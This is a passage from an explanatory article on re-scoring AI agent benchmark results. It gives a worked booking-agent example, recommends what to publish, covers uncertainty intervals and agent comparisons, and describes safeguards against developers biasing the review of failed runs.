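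These findings are leads for people to check. In *VADE* (2026), human review confirmed faults in 12 of the 15 finance tasks that people had flagged. When two models looked for faults in one group of tasks, one flagged 14 and the other flagged 12, but human review confirmed only five. A team that deleted every flagged task would lose many good ones.

### A worked example

Suppose a travel company runs its booking agent 200 times. The grader passes 140 runs and fails 60, for a raw score of 70%. Reviewers sort the 60 failed runs into 36 errors, 9 wrongly rejected runs, 3 runs on broken tasks and 12 preference-dependent runs. They also read 40 randomly chosen passed runs and find that 4 are errors, which suggests about 14 errors among all 140.

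The 3 runs on broken tasks drop out, leaving 197. If the preference-dependent runs count against the agent, its success rate is:

$$\frac{140 - 14 + 9}{200 - 3} = \frac{135}{197} \approx 68.5\%$$

If they count as successes, it is:

$$\frac{135 + 12}{197} = \frac{147}{197} \approx 74.6\%$$

The raw 70% is close to the lower figure only because the grader's mistakes nearly cancel out. It passed about 14 runs that it should have failed and failed 9 that it should have passed.

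The 74.6% is the share of runs without an objective error, and it may not match the success rate at any one company. Suppose that in all 12 preference-dependent fails, the agent granted a refund for a moved conference, which the answer key marks as wrong. In some passing runs, the agent will have refused such a refund. If reviewers find 2 of these among the 40 sampled passes, there are probably about 7 among all 135. A company that allows the refunds would accept the 12 fails and reject the 7 passes, so its success rate would be (135 + 12 − 7) / 197, or 71.1%. A company that forbids them would get 135 / 197, or 68.5%. Reviewers therefore have to mark preference-dependent choices in passing runs as well.

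The sample of passes is the largest source of uncertainty in the calculation. Finding 4 errors in 40 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 4% to 23%, or 6 to 32 of the 140 passes. That would put the lower success rate between 59% and 73%, a 14-point range, compared with the 6 points that depend on preferences. If the team has time to read more runs, it should choose passes.

### What to publish

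| What to publish | In the example |
|---|---|
| Raw score | 140 of 200 (70%) |
| Error rate | About 50 of 197 (25.4%) |
| Preference-dependent share | About 19 of 197 (9.6%), from 12 fails and 7 passes |
| Result under each named deployer setting | 71.1% if moved conferences qualify for a refund, 68.5% if they don't |
| Exclusions | 3 runs, with the task and the reason for each |
| Individual ratings | Every reviewer's label and stated reading for the 100 runs they read |

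The settings should have names that a deployer would recognise, such as "refunds allowed for moved conferences". A reader can then choose the score that fits their policy. "Strict" and "lenient" would be poor names, because a company may be strict about refunds but lenient about seats.

*AOS-Bench* (2026) is a good model for reporting exclusions. It lists eleven excluded tasks and gives the criterion for excluding most of them. A zero doesn't count if the grader's output contains no test result, since the grader then never judged the work. The paper also discloses that two of the tasks it kept write to the same file, so they can't both pass when an agent does them in one session, and in 75 trials they never did. Keeping them lowers every agent's score a little, but the disclosure lets readers see why.

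Each figure also needs an interval. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) attributes about 54% of the variance in its agents' scores to differences between repeated runs of the same set-up. If the 200 runs in the example were five attempts at each of 40 tasks, the team should calculate the interval from the 40 tasks, because attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together. Zhu and colleagues also recommend publishing the score of a trivial agent. Readers would have seen the problem with τ-bench at once if its results had included the 38% that an agent scores by doing nothing.

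### The cost of re-reading

Reading 60 failed runs and 40 passing runs at 20 minutes each takes about 33 hours, and a second reviewer doubles that. Reviewers cannot read every run in a large benchmark with dozens of agents. But many faults are in the task itself, so repairing one check can correct every agent's result on that task. Tu and colleagues spent less than $15 on the five-model audit of 50 biology tasks, and people took less than an hour to sort the findings that did not match an expert correction.

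Even when models make a first pass over the runs, people still have much of the reading to do. In the computer-use audit, people read 104 of the 150 runs, mostly because the models' diagnoses often differed. A team that needs only a corrected score can skip the diagnoses and have people read the runs to which the models gave different first labels, plus a random sample of the rest. A smaller team can read 30 fails and 30 passes and publish the wide interval that results.

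### Comparing agents

Reporting several success rates for each agent makes a ranking harder to read. But one agent may lead under one refund policy and trail under another, so a single ranking would mislead readers who use the other policy. A leaderboard can still sort agents by one success rate if it states which setting that rate applies to.

Even when the models' ranking stays the same, the size of the lead can depend on how the judge treats runs whose outcome is uncertain. *Same Executions, Different Gaps* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) compared two older models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen2.5-VL-72B, on 300 web tasks. When a model judge had to decide whether each run had probably succeeded, Claude led by 8.33 points. When the same judge could pass a run only if the record supported success, the lead shrank to 1.33 points. When the judge could also mark runs "unresolved", it did so for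 23.2% of Claude's runs and 12.7% of Qwen's, while Qwen had more clear failures, a difference that a single pass rate would not show.

Correcting each agent's score separately can make the comparison between agents less accurate. In one test, the judge scored both agents about 6 points too low, so the difference between their scores was off by only 0.7 points. After separate corrections, one score was 1.5 points too low and the other was 5.4 points too high. Both scores were closer to the truth, but the difference between them was now off by 6.9 points.

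Wang and colleagues instead estimate the lead directly. People label both agents' runs on the same random sample of tasks, and the automatic grader's verdicts on all tasks adjust for an unrepresentative sample:

$$\hat{\mu} = \bar{Y}_S + \hat{\beta}\,(\bar{Z} - \bar{Z}_S)$$

$\bar{Y}_S$ is the lead people find in the sample, $\bar{Z}_S$ is the lead the grader finds there, and $\bar{Z}$ is the lead the grader finds on all tasks. The weight $\hat{\beta}$ reflects how closely the grader's verdicts follow the human ones. Suppose people find a lead of 6 points on 50 tasks, the grader finds 8 points on the same 50 but 5 on the full set, and the weight is 0.5. The estimate is 6 + 0.5 × (5 − 8), or 4.5 points. With 50 labelled pairs, this method was more accurate than the human sample alone for the agents studied.

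### Keeping developers from explaining failures away

A developer who dislikes a low score has a reason to label errors as preferences. The risk is greatest when the developer re-reads only the failed runs, because that can raise the score but never lower it. In the worked example, correcting only the failed runs would give a score of 149 of 197 (75.6%), or 161 of 197 (81.7%) if preference-dependent runs count as successes. Re-reading the passed runs as well lowers these scores to 68.5% and 74.6%.

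Exclusion rules can have the same bias without anyone intending it. For *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026), researchers read 1,910 exchanges with a simulated user and found that 11% of the simulated user's decisions were wrong. They excluded a run only if the wrong decision could have affected a criterion that the run had failed, so a run that passed because of a wrong decision stayed in. As a check that other teams can copy, they also tried excluding every run with a wrong decision, and no result moved by more than 2 points.

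The choice of reviewer also matters. On the same 104 computer-use runs, one reviewer's share of wrong verdicts was more than twice another's, so a developer could pick the reviewer whose verdicts suited them. Reviewers should come from outside the agent's team and should not know which agent produced a run. The team should fix its exclusion rules before it sees the scores and apply them to every agent.

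Having to write down a reading on each side also makes failures harder to excuse. For example, nobody could find an admissible reading of the Lisbon request under which a flight on 13 June would be acceptable. If the individual ratings are public, a rival developer or a customer can look up the 12 disputed refunds, read the clause and recalculate the score.
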